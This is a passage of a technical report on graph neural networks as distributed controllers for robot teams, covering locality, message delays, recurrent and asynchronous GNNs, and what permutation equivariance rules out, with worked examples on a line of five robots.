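Many GNNs use something more flexible than a graph filter. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, described a common form for at least eight earlier models, three of them built for molecules. In each round, node $i$ computes

$$m_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} M(h_i, h_j, e_{ij}), \qquad h_i' = U(h_i, m_i)$$

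where $h_i$ is what node $i$ currently holds, $e_{ij}$ describes the edge, and $M$ and $U$ are learned functions, often neural networks. Each neighbour $j$ only has to send $h_j$, and agent $i$ can evaluate $M$ itself. The sum runs over neighbours alone, so one round has reach 1 whatever $M$ and $U$ are, and $L$ rounds have reach $L$. Cao and Furieri (2025), in *Distributed Control of Network Systems*, use a GNN of this kind to meet the requirement that each agent act only on data from its $K$-hop neighbourhood.

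Agent $i$ must also have the edge data $e_{ij}$. A neighbour's relative position is usually available, since a robot can measure it or compute it from a message.

Attention lets an agent give its neighbours different weights depending on what they hold. In the graph attention networks that Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) introduced, agent $i$ computes a score $e_{ij}$ for each neighbour $j$ from $h_i$ and $h_j$, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

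$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{m \in \mathcal{N}_i \cup \{i\}} \exp(e_{im})}$$

The softmax combines values from several agents, so step 4 does not cover it. It is still local because its denominator includes only terms from agent $i$ and its neighbours. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ act like a row of a support matrix, with each agent computing its own row at run time.

Software usually computes the attention scores for all pairs of agents and then applies a mask. As *Convolution, attention and structure embedding* (2019) explains, a mask applied before the softmax cancels the influence of the masked inputs. Suppose an agent ignores its own score and has two neighbours with score 1 each, while a distant agent has score 3. Masking before the softmax gives each neighbour a weight of 0.5. Masking after the softmax gives each neighbour only 0.11, because the distant agent's score is still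 in the denominator. The distant agent's data therefore still affect the action, even though the mask keeps them out of the weighted sum.

Recent robot controllers use the local form. *GAMBIT* (2026), a method for planning the trajectories of many robots, restricts attention to the communication graph and uses relative positions as edge data. *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning* (2026) uses $L$ attention layers, each of which requires one round of messages between direct neighbours.

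### Masked gains and separate networks

Some controllers other than GNNs are also local by construction. The oldest alternative is a linear controller $u = Kx$ in which the designer fixes some entries of the gain matrix $K$ at zero. If $K_{ij} = 0$ whenever agents $i$ and $j$ are more than two hops apart, every choice of the remaining entries gives a distributed controller with reach 2, and training does not change the zeros.

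Deleting the distant entries of the optimal central gain matrix generally does not give the best masked gain. In the earlier example with three agents in a line, the optimal central action for agent 1 was $-0.375x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.125x_3$. Suppose that agent 1 cannot see $x_3$, agent 3 cannot see $x_1$, and the three numbers are independent with mean zero. Agent 1's best rule is then $-0.4x_1 + 0.25x_2$. The weight on $x_1$ changes because agent 3 no longer reacts to $x_1$. This lowers agent 2's best weight on $x_1$ from 0.25 to 0.2, so agent 2 moves less toward agent 1, and agent 1 has to move further itself.

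For five robots in a line, a masked gain with reach 2 has 19 free entries when each robot has one number in and one out, while a graph filter of order 2 has three taps. With 50 robots, the masked gain has 244 entries and the filter still has three taps. The extra entries let the masked gain treat every pair of robots differently, so it can represent any linear rule with that reach, including every graph filter of order 2. But with a masked gain, the robots generally have to forward individual states rather than sums, a robot that joins later has no gains, and the rule is still linear.

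A separate neural network at each agent, fed only with data from nearby agents, removes the restriction to linear rules. Gama and Sojoudi compared this design with a GNN on random linear systems of 50 nodes, with links between nearest neighbours. They divided each cost by a lower bound on what any distributed controller can achieve:

| Controller | Parameters | Median cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
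| Separate network at each node | 3,200 | 1.100 | 0.017 |
| GNN | 80 | 1.105 | 0.030 |
| Linear graph filter | 320 | 1.118 | 0.025 |

The separate networks did better than the GNN by less than half a percentage point, which is much smaller than the variation between random systems, and they used 40 times as many parameters. Gama and Sojoudi think the separate networks' larger family of functions helped because training data were plentiful in this simulation. The GNN's shared rule can also be applied to a 51st node, whereas with separate networks the new node would have to copy another node's rule.

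### Design choices that break locality

In a simulation, one computer holds every row of $X$ in memory, so a layer that mixes all the rows runs without an error, and the extra information may well improve the results. The mistake only becomes obvious when real robots need data they haven't received. A simple test is to change the raw state of an agent outside another's reach and check that the other's action does not change at all. The same check after adding or removing distant links tests for leaks through the graph.

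Gama and Sojoudi divide $S$ by its largest eigenvalue so that repeated multiplication cannot make the signal grow without bound. This eigenvalue depends on every link in the network. For five robots in a line it is 1.73, and if a sixth joins at the far end it becomes 1.80, so each entry of robot 1's row shrinks by 4% although nothing near robot 1 has changed. The division therefore gives each agent one number about the shape of the whole network, but no other agent's state. On a fixed graph, as in their experiments, engineers can compute the number once and store it in every agent. If the links change, they can divide by a constant that is safe for all expected graphs, such as the largest number of neighbours a robot may have, or use the neighbour average $D^{-1}A$ instead.

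*Normalisation layers.* Many neural networks rescale their intermediate numbers by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, which makes training easier. What matters is which numbers go into the mean. Eliasof, Schönlieb and colleagues (2024), in *GRANOLA*, sort the common layers this way:

| Layer | Mean taken over | Local at run time? |
|---|---|---|
| BatchNorm | all nodes of all graphs in the batch | only with averages saved from training |
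| InstanceNorm, GraphNorm, PairNorm | all nodes of one graph | no |
| LayerNorm, graph version | all nodes and all features of one graph | no |
| LayerNorm, node version | the features of one node | yes |

If the five robots hold $(5, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ and subtract the team's mean, they get $(4, -1, -1, -1, -1)$. Robot 5's value now depends on robot 1, four hops away, although no message has been sent. Normalizing across the team leaks a mean and a standard deviation per feature, which may be enough to solve a task like flocking, where the centralized rule depends on the average velocity. The simplest fix is the node version of LayerNorm. BatchNorm is also safe if the robots use constants saved from training, as most software does after training.

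Eliasof and colleagues propose a layer that uses each node's own mean and gets its scaling factors from a small extra GNN. They did not design it for control, but it would also be local, as long as the reach includes the extra GNN's layers.

Global pooling and virtual nodes can give agents information from outside their $k$-hop neighbourhoods. To predict a property of a whole molecule, Gilmer and colleagues combine the final numbers of all its atoms in a *readout*. This is right for molecules, but a controller that feeds a readout back to its agents gives each of them information about the whole team. A virtual node, an artificial node with an edge to every agent, does the same in two rounds, since any two agents are then at most two hops apart. Pooling only over each agent's $k$-hop neighbourhood avoids the problem. A real base station within radio range of every agent can be a node of the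 communication graph, but it is then a single point of failure again.

The standard attention layer of a language model lets every position attend to every other. If the positions are robots, every robot's state can affect every robot's action in one layer. Masking the scores of non-neighbors before the softmax prevents this. A policy without attention has the same problem if it sums messages from "all other agents". Zhou and colleagues steer three ground robots with such a sum, which is a local rule only while all three are within radio range of one another.

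No architecture can remove global information that is already in the input features $x_i$. A robot's velocity relative to the team's average depends on every robot's velocity, and its position relative to the swarm's centre depends on every robot's position. Designers can instead use differences from neighbours, or let the robots estimate the average with extra rounds of messages. Features computed from neighbours' data also extend a filter's reach. In the flocking experiments of Gama and colleagues, each robot's input includes the sum of its velocity differences from its neighbours, so a filter of order $K$ uses velocities from up to $K+1$ hops away.

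Training can use global information as long as the deployed controller does not. In reinforcement learning, a *critic* is a second network that estimates how well the controller is doing, and training uses this estimate to adjust the controller. A central critic can use every robot's state because engineers discard it after training. The controller's weights are then constant, so they cannot contain information about a distant robot's current state. *AssemblyGrid v1* (2026), a benchmark for teams of production robots, allows global information in training for the same reason.

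Training with a central critic does not always work better than training with a GNN critic. Cao and Furieri trained distributed controllers for five simulated agents that had to reach their goals without colliding. The average reward was 274 with a GNN as the critic and 150 with a fully connected network as a central critic.

### What lies outside the family

Every GNN with a local support matrix is a distributed controller, but such GNNs make up only a minority of distributed controllers. On the line of five robots, a GNN with reach 2 cannot represent any rule in which robot 1 uses information it has received about robot 5. Adding layers would fix that, but there are other rules that a GNN cannot represent with any number of layers.

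Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2019), in *Approximation Ratios of Graph Neural Networks for Combinatorial Problems*, proved that classes of GNNs correspond to classes of distributed algorithms. In the usual GNN, each node sends the same message to all its neighbours and cannot tell which of them sent what. They showed that, when nodes have finitely many possible features, such networks solve exactly the problems that distributed algorithms with the same restrictions can solve in a fixed number of rounds. Algorithms can solve strictly more problems if each node numbers its links and can send a different message over each.

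An ordinary GNN cannot pick out exactly one of the outer nodes of a star graph if those nodes all start with the same features. Suppose a hub robot is linked to four others, all in identical condition, and a charger has room for one. The hub can call one of them over with a single message over a single link. An ordinary GNN computes the same numbers for all four in every layer, so either all of them go or none do. Real robots usually differ a little in position or battery level, and a GNN can then tell them apart, so the limit matters most when agents are alike in everything they measure.

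Giving each agent a unique identifier removes this obstacle. Loukas (2019), in *What graph neural networks cannot learn*, proved that message-passing GNNs can then compute anything a standard model of distributed computing can, provided they have enough layers, hold enough numbers per node and use sufficiently expressive functions. Even with identifiers and unlimited computing power at each node, a GNN with $d$ layers and $w$ numbers per node cannot approximate shortest paths within any constant factor unless $d\sqrt{w}$ grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of nodes, up to logarithmic factors. This is a worst-case result, so a smaller GNN fails on some graphs but may succeed on others.

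The best distributed controller may not be a GNN. In Witsenhausen's problem, controller 1 pushes the state to a value that is easy to recognise, and controller 2 works out which value it was. A GNN runs the same rule at every agent, so it could imitate these two different controllers only if each agent's state included a label for its role. Even then, by Lu and Li's theorem, a finite network with the usual nonlinearities could only approximate the optimum.

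## What happens when messages take time and the network changes?

A graph filter of order $K$ multiplies the current states $X(t)$ by $S$ up to $K$ times, and each multiplication takes a round of messages. The examples so far kept the robots' values fixed while the messages travelled, but in a working system the values change in the meantime, and the links may change too. Whether the filter can run as written depends on how long a round takes compared with the time between actions.

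### Two clocks

Agents in a network system exchange messages on one time scale and act on another. If each agent acts ten times a second and a communication round takes 5 milliseconds, a filter of order 3 finishes within 15 of the 100 milliseconds between actions. The states have hardly changed by then, so the agents can use the ordinary filter, $\sum_k S^kX(t)H_k$.

If a round takes as long as a whole action step, information travels only one hop per step, so the ordinary filter needs data that have not arrived. If $m$ rounds fit into a step and agents act as soon as they have read their own sensors, the newest state available from $k$ hops away is $\lceil k/m \rceil$ steps old. With three rounds per step, for example, data from seven hops away are three steps old.

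Gama and colleagues use both extremes, with path-planning robots that can stand still until their messages arrive and a flock that gets one exchange per 0.01-second step. The linear-quadratic controller of Gama and Sojoudi computes $U(t)$ from $X(t)$, so it assumes fast messages, and its reported costs include no penalty for delay. Yang and Matni (2021), in *Communication Topology Co-Design in Graph Recurrent Neural Network Based Distributed Control*, point out that this kind of controller has to collect data from several hops away instantly. They expect it to outperform a comparable controller that respects the delays, so they use it as a baseline.

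Agents can also wait for the messages and act late, but each extra round makes the delay more harmful. The planner in *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning* limits this harm by running its GNN only twice a second. The two-layer GNN gives each simulated quadrotor a new intermediate goal, and a separate controller on each quadrotor steers towards it 100 times a second. When the two communication rounds together took 0.2 seconds, ten quadrotors needed 3.8% longer to form a circle and 5.5% longer to spread out over a zone. At 0.6 seconds, which is longer than the interval between plans, they needed 32% and 39% longer. Earlier GNN planners for this task use four or five layers, so at 0.1 seconds per round they would be 0.4 to 0.5 seconds late.

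On four real quadrotors, a round of communication took 26 milliseconds on average. The simulated flock acts every 10 milliseconds, so radios like these would be too slow for even one round per step.

### The unit-delay filter

If there is time for only one round per step, the agents can spread the rounds of the filter over several steps. At each step, every agent sends the sums it currently holds, and its neighbours add them up at the next step. Let $S(t)$ be the support matrix for the links at time $t$. The sums then follow

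$$Y_0(t) = X(t), \qquad Y_k(t) = S(t)\,Y_{k-1}(t-1)$$

Substituting repeatedly gives $Y_1(t) = S(t)X(t-1)$, then $Y_2(t) = S(t)S(t-1)X(t-2)$, and so on. Weighting each sum with its tap gives the *unit-delay filter*:

$$U(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} S(t)\,S(t-1)\cdots S(t-k+1)\,X(t-k)\,H_k$$

The $k=0$ term is $X(t)H_0$, with no matrix in front. Information from $k$ hops away is $k$ steps old, as the local information structure requires.

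This example again uses the five robots in a line, with the adjacency matrix and the taps 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Robot 1 now reads 5 at time $t-2$, 6 at $t-1$ and 7 at $t$, and the other robots always read 0.

| Output at time $t$ | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 4 | Robot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant messages | 8.75 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |
| One step per hop | 8.25 | 3 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |

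With delays, robot 2 uses the 6 and robot 3 uses the 5. Even robot 1 gets a different result, $7 + 0.25 \times 5 = 8.25$, because its own value comes back from robot 2 two steps late.

The two filters agree when the readings are constant, so the effect of the delay depends on how much the states change within $K$ steps. Gama and colleagues limit their robots' acceleration to 10 m/s², so each velocity changes by at most 0.1 m/s per step. A velocity from three hops away is therefore wrong by at most about 0.3 m/s, while the robots start with random velocities of up to 3 m/s in each direction. This limit on the error would be ten times as large if the robots exchanged messages only ten times a second.

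Delays add up across stacked layers, just as their reaches do. A value that crosses two hops in the first layer and one in the second arrives three steps old.

### Links that come and go

The unit-delay filter uses a separate matrix for each step because the network can change while data travel through it. Suppose robots 1 and 2 are in range only at time $t-1$, and robots 2 and 3 only at time $t$. Robot 1's reading from $t-2$ reaches robot 2 at $t-1$ and robot 3 at $t$, although no path connected robots 1 and 3 at any single moment. If the two links had appeared in the opposite order, the reading would not have reached robot 3.

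The taps do not depend on the links, so the robots can keep using the same ones as the network changes. Cao and Furieri note that GNNs are Lipschitz with respect to changes in the graph, so a small change in the links changes the output by at most a proportional amount.

A flock's communication links also depend on its controller. In simulations with quadrotors, Tolstaya and colleagues sometimes saw a small, fast group escape from the rest. Its members kept flocking together but could not rejoin the others, because messages no longer passed between the two groups. A filter that respects the communication graph cannot repair such a split, and the controller had no constraint to keep the network connected.

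### One step of the aggregation GNN

The flocking controller of Tolstaya and colleagues, which they call an *aggregation GNN*, shows what a robot has to do to run such a filter. Each robot keeps a list of $K$ entries, $Y_0$ to $Y_{K-1}$, and each entry is as long as a state. At every time step the robot does the following:

1. It receives the lists that its neighbours sent at the end of the previous step.
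2. It adds up the neighbours' first entries to get its own second entry, their second entries to get its third, and so on. Their last entries drop out.
3. It reads its own sensors and puts the result in its first entry.
4. It feeds the whole list into a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 numbers, and the output is its acceleration. All robots use the same weights.
5. It sends its new list to its neighbours.

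For the five robots in a line, with $K=3$ and one number per state, the lists develop like this (assuming they were all zero before $t-2$):

| Time | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robots 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t-2$ | (5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| $t-1$ | (6, 0, 0) | (0, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| $t$ | (7, 0, 5) | (0, 6, 0) | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) |

At each step, the 5 moves over by one robot and one place in the list. Weighting the last row by the taps 1, 0.5 and 0.25 gives the same delayed outputs as before.

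In the flock, each state has six numbers, so with $K=3$ a robot sends 18 numbers per step, however large the swarm is. Receivers discard the last six, so 12 would be enough.

The first layer of the small network multiplies the 18 numbers by an $18 \times 32$ matrix made of three $6 \times 32$ blocks, one for each entry of the list. These blocks are the taps $H_0$, $H_1$ and $H_2$. The aggregation GNN is therefore a unit-delay filter of order 2 followed by a nonlinearity and further layers that need no messages.

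Training cannot change what the robots send, because the messages are plain sums of states. But collision avoidance depends nonlinearly on the distances between robots, which a sum of raw positions does not preserve, so Tolstaya and colleagues choose the six numbers by hand. Two are sums of the velocity differences with the neighbours, and the other four are sums of relative positions divided by the second or fourth power of the distance. The central flocking rule contains the same terms.

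*Learning Decentralized Swarms Using Rotation Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2025) builds on the same recursion. Increasing $K$ by one adds another summary that every robot must store and pass on.

### What K counts

Papers on these controllers define $K$ in two ways. Tolstaya and colleagues count the entries in the list, so $K=3$ means two exchanges, and a robot with $K=1$ sends nothing. Gama and colleagues count the exchanges, so their $K=3$ is Tolstaya's $K=4$. Yang and Matni count the terms in their delayed filter but the exchanges in their ordinary GNN layers. In this report's formulas, $K$ is the number of exchanges, except in the list above.

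In both flocking studies, the reach is one hop longer than the number of exchanges because a robot's own six numbers already include data from its neighbours. This also makes the data fresher, so after two exchanges a robot uses data from three hops away that are only two steps old.

### A hidden state extends the reach

A unit-delay filter of order 2 never uses anything from three hops away, however long it runs. A recurrent GNN removes this limit, because each agent passes on a hidden state that it updates at every step. In the compact version of Yang and Matni, the matrix $Z(t)$ holds the hidden states of all agents and

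$$Z(t) = \sigma\big(S\,Z(t-1)\,W + X(t)\,F\big), \qquad U(t) = Z(t)\,G$$

Training sets the matrices $W$, $F$ and $G$, which all agents share. Each step multiplies by $S$ once, so the agents need one round of messages per step.

Leaving out the nonlinearity $\sigma$ and substituting the formula into itself shows where the information comes from:

$$U(t) = X(t)FG + S\,X(t-1)\,FWG + S^2X(t-2)\,FW^2G + \dots$$

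This is a unit-delay filter with infinitely many taps, $H_k = FW^kG$. Its reach grows by one hop per step, while each message stays the same length as the hidden state. However, the designer cannot choose the taps freely, because the same $W$ produces all of them.

On the line, let $F$ and $G$ be 1 and $W$ be 0.5. The taps are then 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and at time $t$ the robots hold $(8.25, 3, 1.25, 0, 0)$, as before. If robot 1 reads 8 at the next step, the hidden states become $(9.5, 4.75, 1.5, 0.625, 0)$. Robot 4's state now includes robot 1's first reading, three steps old and with a weight of one eighth. The filter of order 2 could not have given it that reading. A reading from ten hops away would arrive ten steps late with a weight of about one thousandth.

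The hidden state can also grow at every step. On this line, each step multiplies the old hidden state by at most $0.5 \times 1.73 = 0.87$, so old readings fade. In a group of 100 robots all within range of each other, the factor could reach 49.5, and a tanh would keep the hidden values bounded only by pushing them all close to ±1. Normalising the support matrix avoids this.

Gama and colleagues use a more general form, with one full unit-delay filter for the new readings and another for the hidden states. It did best in their flocking tests, but with 64 hidden numbers and three exchanges it has 18,048 coefficients, compared with 1,664 for their GNN without memory. Each robot would have to send 210 numbers per step instead of 18, because it would also send sums of hidden states.

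A controller can also use stored data as its memory. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Decentralized Flocking Controllers with Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Network* that flocks relying only on delayed states from distant robots can break up into small clusters. Their controller also collects a short history of the states of each robot's direct neighbours. One transformer processes the delayed states and another the history, and a small feed-forward network computes the robot's acceleration from both results.

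### Late, lost and out-of-step messages

The unit-delay filter assumes that every message takes exactly one step. A lost message has the same effect as a missing link, and Gama and colleagues suggest modelling losses by adjusting $S(t)$. In the line example, if robot 2's message to robot 3 is lost at time $t$, robot 3 outputs 0 instead of 1.25. The error disappears at the next step, when robot 3 receives a newer sum. In a recurrent GNN the error lasts longer, because robot 3's wrong hidden state goes into its next message.

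Late messages are harder to handle. If robot 3 adds a sum that is one step too old to one that arrived on time, no robot further along can separate the two. One remedy is to label messages with their age and decide how to handle late ones before adding them up. In the *NeuroMesh* software of Zhou and colleagues, each message has a time stamp and a sequence number. A robot keeps only the newest message from each neighbour and deletes any that are too old for the task. It can then wait for the missing messages or compute with those it has, if necessary with its own data alone.

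Recent work also lets the trained network use the age of the data. In *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026), the edges of each robot's graph carry the age of the information about the task or robot at the other end. These ages let the policy distinguish missing data from old data, and they replace a recurrent memory. The swarm policy in *EgoSwarm* (2026) weights neighbours' messages by age, uncertainty and link quality. When 30% of messages were lost and the rest were delayed by 100 milliseconds, its mean success rate fell from 72.2% to 66.7%.

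Training does not always have to include delays, and in one study it mattered more to match which robots could exchange data. In *MAST*, Owerko, Vatnsdal and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, which is not a GNN in the sense used here, to steer 100 simulated robots to 100 goals. They trained it with instant messages and tested it with a delay at every hop. One version had learned to use data from all robots, including some that no chain of links could reach. Its success rate fell from 0.9 to just over 0.8 when each hop took a full one-second control step. A second version, trained with data only from robots connected by some path, kept its success rate at every delay.

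Delays were less of a problem in this task, though, because the robots moved at most 5 metres per step in an area one kilometre wide. Even a position from ten hops away was at most 50 metres off. The robots also forwarded individual messages instead of sums, up to 100 lists of 256 numbers each.

In all these systems the agents still act in step. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) instead trains a graph transformer with agents that act at different times. In *Graph Neural Networks Gone Hogwild*, Solodova, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied what goes wrong when agents run an ordinary layered GNN without a common clock. In the second round of the line example, robot 3 should receive robot 2's first sum, 5. If robot 2 has not updated yet, robot 3 receives its starting value, 0, and outputs 0 instead of 1.25. The output depends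 on the order in which the robots update, and Solodova and colleagues show that the errors can be arbitrarily large.

They propose GNNs whose output is the solution of an equation instead of the result of a fixed number of layers. For example, let each robot on the line repeatedly set

$$h_i = x_i + 0.25\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} h_j$$

With $x = (5,0,0,0,0)$, the values settle at about $(5.36, 1.44, 0.38, 0.10, 0.03)$. No robot has more than two neighbours, so a robot's error after an update is at most half the largest error in its neighbours' values. The robots therefore arrive at the same numbers in whatever order they update, even if they use old messages. Solodova and colleagues prove this kind of convergence for a whole class of GNNs, provided that each agent updates at least once in every $B$ clock ticks and uses data less than $B$ ticks old. *Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion*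 (2026) proves a similar result for another architecture.

The guarantee restricts what the network can compute, because each update has to shrink errors. Earlier GNNs of this type ensured that by using only linear messages. Solodova and colleagues instead have the agents jointly minimise a convex function built from neural networks. This design did better than the earlier ones on tasks modelled on multi-agent systems.

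The proofs also assume that the inputs stay fixed until the values have settled. On the line, ten updates reduce the error about a thousandfold, which is fast enough if ten updates fit between two actions. If only one fits, each robot reads new data before the values have settled, and the update becomes $Z(t) = 0.25\,S\,Z(t-1) + X(t)$, which is the recurrent GNN of Yang and Matni without its nonlinearity.

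## What does permutation equivariance demand, and what does it rule out?

All robots use the same graph filter taps. The labels 1 to 5 in the examples only set the order of the robots' states as rows of a matrix. Renumbering the robots only reorders the actions a GNN returns. This property, *permutation equivariance*, lets all agents share one rule. It also forces some agents to act alike even when the task needs them to act differently.

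### Relabelling the agents

A *permutation matrix* $P$ has a single 1 in every row and every column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the state matrix by it gives $PX$, which has the rows of $X$ in a new order. The same relabelling turns the support matrix into $PSP^\top$, with both rows and columns reordered. Multiplying by $P^\top$ restores the old order, so $P^\top P = I$. A controller $\Phi$ is permutation equivariant if, for every $P$,

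$$\Phi(PX;\,PSP^\top) = P\,\Phi(X;\,S)$$

For the graph filter, the proof takes two lines:

$$(PSP^\top)^k = PS(P^\top P)S(P^\top P)\cdots SP^\top = PS^kP^\top$$

$$\sum_{k} (PSP^\top)^k (PX) H_k = \sum_k PS^k(P^\top P)XH_k = P\sum_k S^kXH_k$$

The taps $H_k$ multiply from the right and mix the numbers within each row, so reordering the rows does not affect them. If each agent had its own taps, no single $H_k$ could multiply every row, and the proof would fail.

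A pointwise nonlinearity treats every row in the same way, so $\sigma(PX) = P\sigma(X)$. Relabelling the input therefore relabels the output of every layer in the same way, and the whole network is permutation equivariant. *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, by Gama and colleagues, proves this result. In the unit-delay filter, every matrix $S(t)$ becomes $PS(t)P^\top$, and the inner factors $P^\top P$ cancel in the same way. Message-passing and attention layers are also equivariant, because a sum over neighbours does not depend on their order.

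On the line of five robots, the filter with taps 1, 0.5 and 0.25 turned $(5,0,0,0,0)$ into $(6.25, 2.5, 1.25, 0, 0)$. If we number the robots from the other end, the input becomes $(0,0,0,0,5)$ and the output $(0, 0, 1.25, 2.5, 6.25)$, but every physical robot does what it did before. The line looks the same from both ends, so $PSP^\top = S$. The same calculation therefore also shows that if the labels stay fixed and the 5 moves to the other end of the line, the robots' responses move with it.

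Equivariance and locality are independent properties, and a controller can have either without the other:

| Controller | Local | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|
| GNN with a local support matrix | yes | yes |
| Masked gain, or a separate network at each agent | yes | not in general |
| Central flocking rule | no | yes |
| One fully connected network for the whole team | no | not in general |

### One rule, and more data to learn it from

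Researchers in multi-agent learning have other names for such controllers. *Multi-Agent MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2021) lists "functionally homogeneous policies" and policies with "agent anonymity".

Sharing one rule lets a controller learn more from the same training data. *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (Gama, Ribeiro and Bruna, 2019) describes equivariance as a form of data augmentation. A GNN trained on a sample in one part of a graph also learns how to treat every part that is symmetric to it. On a line of 50 robots, symmetry alone pairs robot 10 only with robot 41. Shared taps and a short reach let the GNN reuse data across many more robots. With a filter of order 2, robots 3 to 48 all have two neighbours on each side within reach, so a single snapshot of the line holds 46 examples of the same rule. A masked gain has separate entries for each of these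 robots, so it learns robot 10's entries only from robot 10's data. But the 46 examples provide less information than 46 independent ones, because nearby robots see much of the same data.

### When the best weights do not depend on the labels

Equivariance would hurt performance if the best controller treated robots differently because of their labels. To specify when labels do not matter, Gama and colleagues call a system permutation invariant if relabelling the states and actions together leaves the cost unchanged, $c(PX, PU) = c(X, U)$. Their Proposition 1 states that for such a system, the taps that best imitate an expert controller under one labelling are also the best under every other.

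The proof compares the training objectives. Let $U^*(X)$ be the expert's actions. Training looks for the taps $\mathcal{H}$ that minimise the expected size of the difference between $\Phi(X; S, \mathcal{H})$ and $U^*(X)$. If the expert is equivariant too, the difference for the relabelled system is

$$\big\|\Phi(PX; PSP^\top, \mathcal{H}) - U^*(PX)\big\| = \big\|P\big(\Phi(X; S, \mathcal{H}) - U^*(X)\big)\big\| = \big\|\Phi(X; S, \mathcal{H}) - U^*(X)\big\|$$

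The last step holds because reordering the rows of a matrix does not change its norm. The two objectives are equal for every choice of taps, so they have the same minimisers. Engineers can train the taps under one numbering of the robots, and the robots can run them under any other without anyone knowing $P$.

The result requires that neither the cost nor the dynamics depend on how the robots are labelled. Gama and colleagues take the condition on the dynamics to follow from $P$ being a permutation, which is true if the robots are identical. But if robot 1 is twice as heavy as the others, swapping its row with robot 2's describes a different physical system. The expert must also be equivariant. Even an optimal expert fails this condition if it breaks ties by letting the lower-numbered robot go first. The proposition covers only exact relabellings of one network, so it doesn't establish what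 happens when the network grows.

### Named targets

Gama and colleagues give an example that fails their condition. Two robots have two targets, and the cost is the distance from robot 1 to target 1 plus the distance from robot 2 to target 2. If robot 1 is at 2 metres along a corridor and robot 2 is at 8 metres, with target 1 at 0 and target 2 at 10, the cost is $2 + 2 = 4$. Swapping the robots' names raises the cost to $8 + 8 = 16$, although nothing has moved. The robot at 2 metres should go left under the first naming and right under the second. A GNN whose inputs are the positions gives that robot the same action both times, so it must be wrong at least once.

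One solution is to change the task so that either robot may serve either target. Gama and colleagues suggest penalizing each robot by its distance to the nearest target, which gives a cost of 4 under both namings. But if the robots start at 2 and 4 metres, both are nearest to target 1, and both can stop there at zero cost while target 2 stays empty. Using the cost of the best assignment of robots to different targets prevents this and still doesn't depend on the names.

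When the task requires each robot to reach its own target, the designer can make the target part of the robot's state. In the path-planning work of Gama and colleagues, each robot has its own destination, and its input contains a map of its surroundings, centred on itself, and the relative direction of its goal. In the corridor, the inputs would be $-2$ for the robot at 2 metres and $+2$ for the robot at 8. Renaming the robots now moves each goal along with its robot, and the cost stays at 4. Swapping the robots' goals instead changes the inputs to $+8$ and $-8$, and the shared rule "move towards your goal" still sends both the right way.

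The same repair works for robots with different dynamics. Suppose two robots weigh 1 and 2 kilograms, each action is a force, and both should accelerate at 1 m/s². They need forces of 1 and 2 newtons. If mass is not an input, a shared rule gives both robots the same force in the same situation, and the heavier one accelerates half as fast. With mass as an input, the same rule can give each robot the right force by multiplying its mass by the desired acceleration. A generator's input could likewise include its inertia and output limit.

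In *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022) mention the cruder option of reserving part of each agent's input for a code that marks its type. Such a code can't describe a type that was absent in training, whereas a rule that takes the mass as a number may still work for a robot of 1.5 kilograms.

### Agents that cannot act differently

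Put a 5 at both ends of the line, so that $x = (5,0,0,0,5)$. The filter's output is $(6.25, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 6.25)$, with the same action at both ends. Other taps, more layers or a hidden state would not change that. Reversing the line leaves both the graph and the signal as they were, so $PSP^\top = S$ and $Px = x$, and equivariance gives

$$\Phi(x; S) = \Phi(Px; PSP^\top) = P\,\Phi(x; S)$$

If mirroring the team leaves its links and inputs unchanged, the controller's output is also mirror-symmetric. Morris and colleagues prove more generally that two agents take equal actions if some relabelling maps one to the other, preserves every link, and maps each agent to one with the same input. If the robots also respond identically to equal actions, their next states are again symmetric, and the symmetry lasts until something outside the controller, such as sensor noise, breaks it.

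Giving symmetric nodes the same output does no harm in a flock that should agree on a velocity, but it matters when neighbours should differ. Gao, Shao and colleagues (2022) study this case in *Decentralized Channel Management in WLANs with Graph Neural Networks*, where Wi-Fi access points choose radio channels and neighbours on the same channel interfere. If two access points are only in range of each other and have equal traffic, a deterministic GNN puts both on the same channel, which is the worst possible choice. Two robots that meet head-on in a corridor can block each other in the same way, and this is one source of the live-locks seen in path planning.

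Computer scientists found this obstacle long before GNNs. In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that in some networks of identical processors without identifiers, no deterministic algorithm can elect a leader. *Revisiting the Role of Coverings in Anonymous Networks* (Casteigts, Métivier and Robson, 2021) explains the argument. Suppose three processors A, B and C form a triangle, and six form a ring in the order A, B, C, A, B, C. Every A in the ring has one B and one C as neighbours, exactly as in the triangle. The algorithm can therefore do twice over in the ring whatever it does in the triangle, and if it elects A in the triangle, the ring gets two leaders. Angluin's processors could tell their links apart, and her model broke ties between two neighbours whenever they interacted. An ordinary GNN has neither advantage, so it can't elect a leader there either.

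Message passing restricts a controller more than equivariance does. Suppose nine robots with equal inputs form two separate groups, a triangle and a ring of six. No relabelling that preserves the links maps a robot in the triangle to one in the ring, so an equivariant controller could treat the two groups differently. A message-passing GNN cannot, because every robot has two neighbours and receives the same messages as every other robot in each round.

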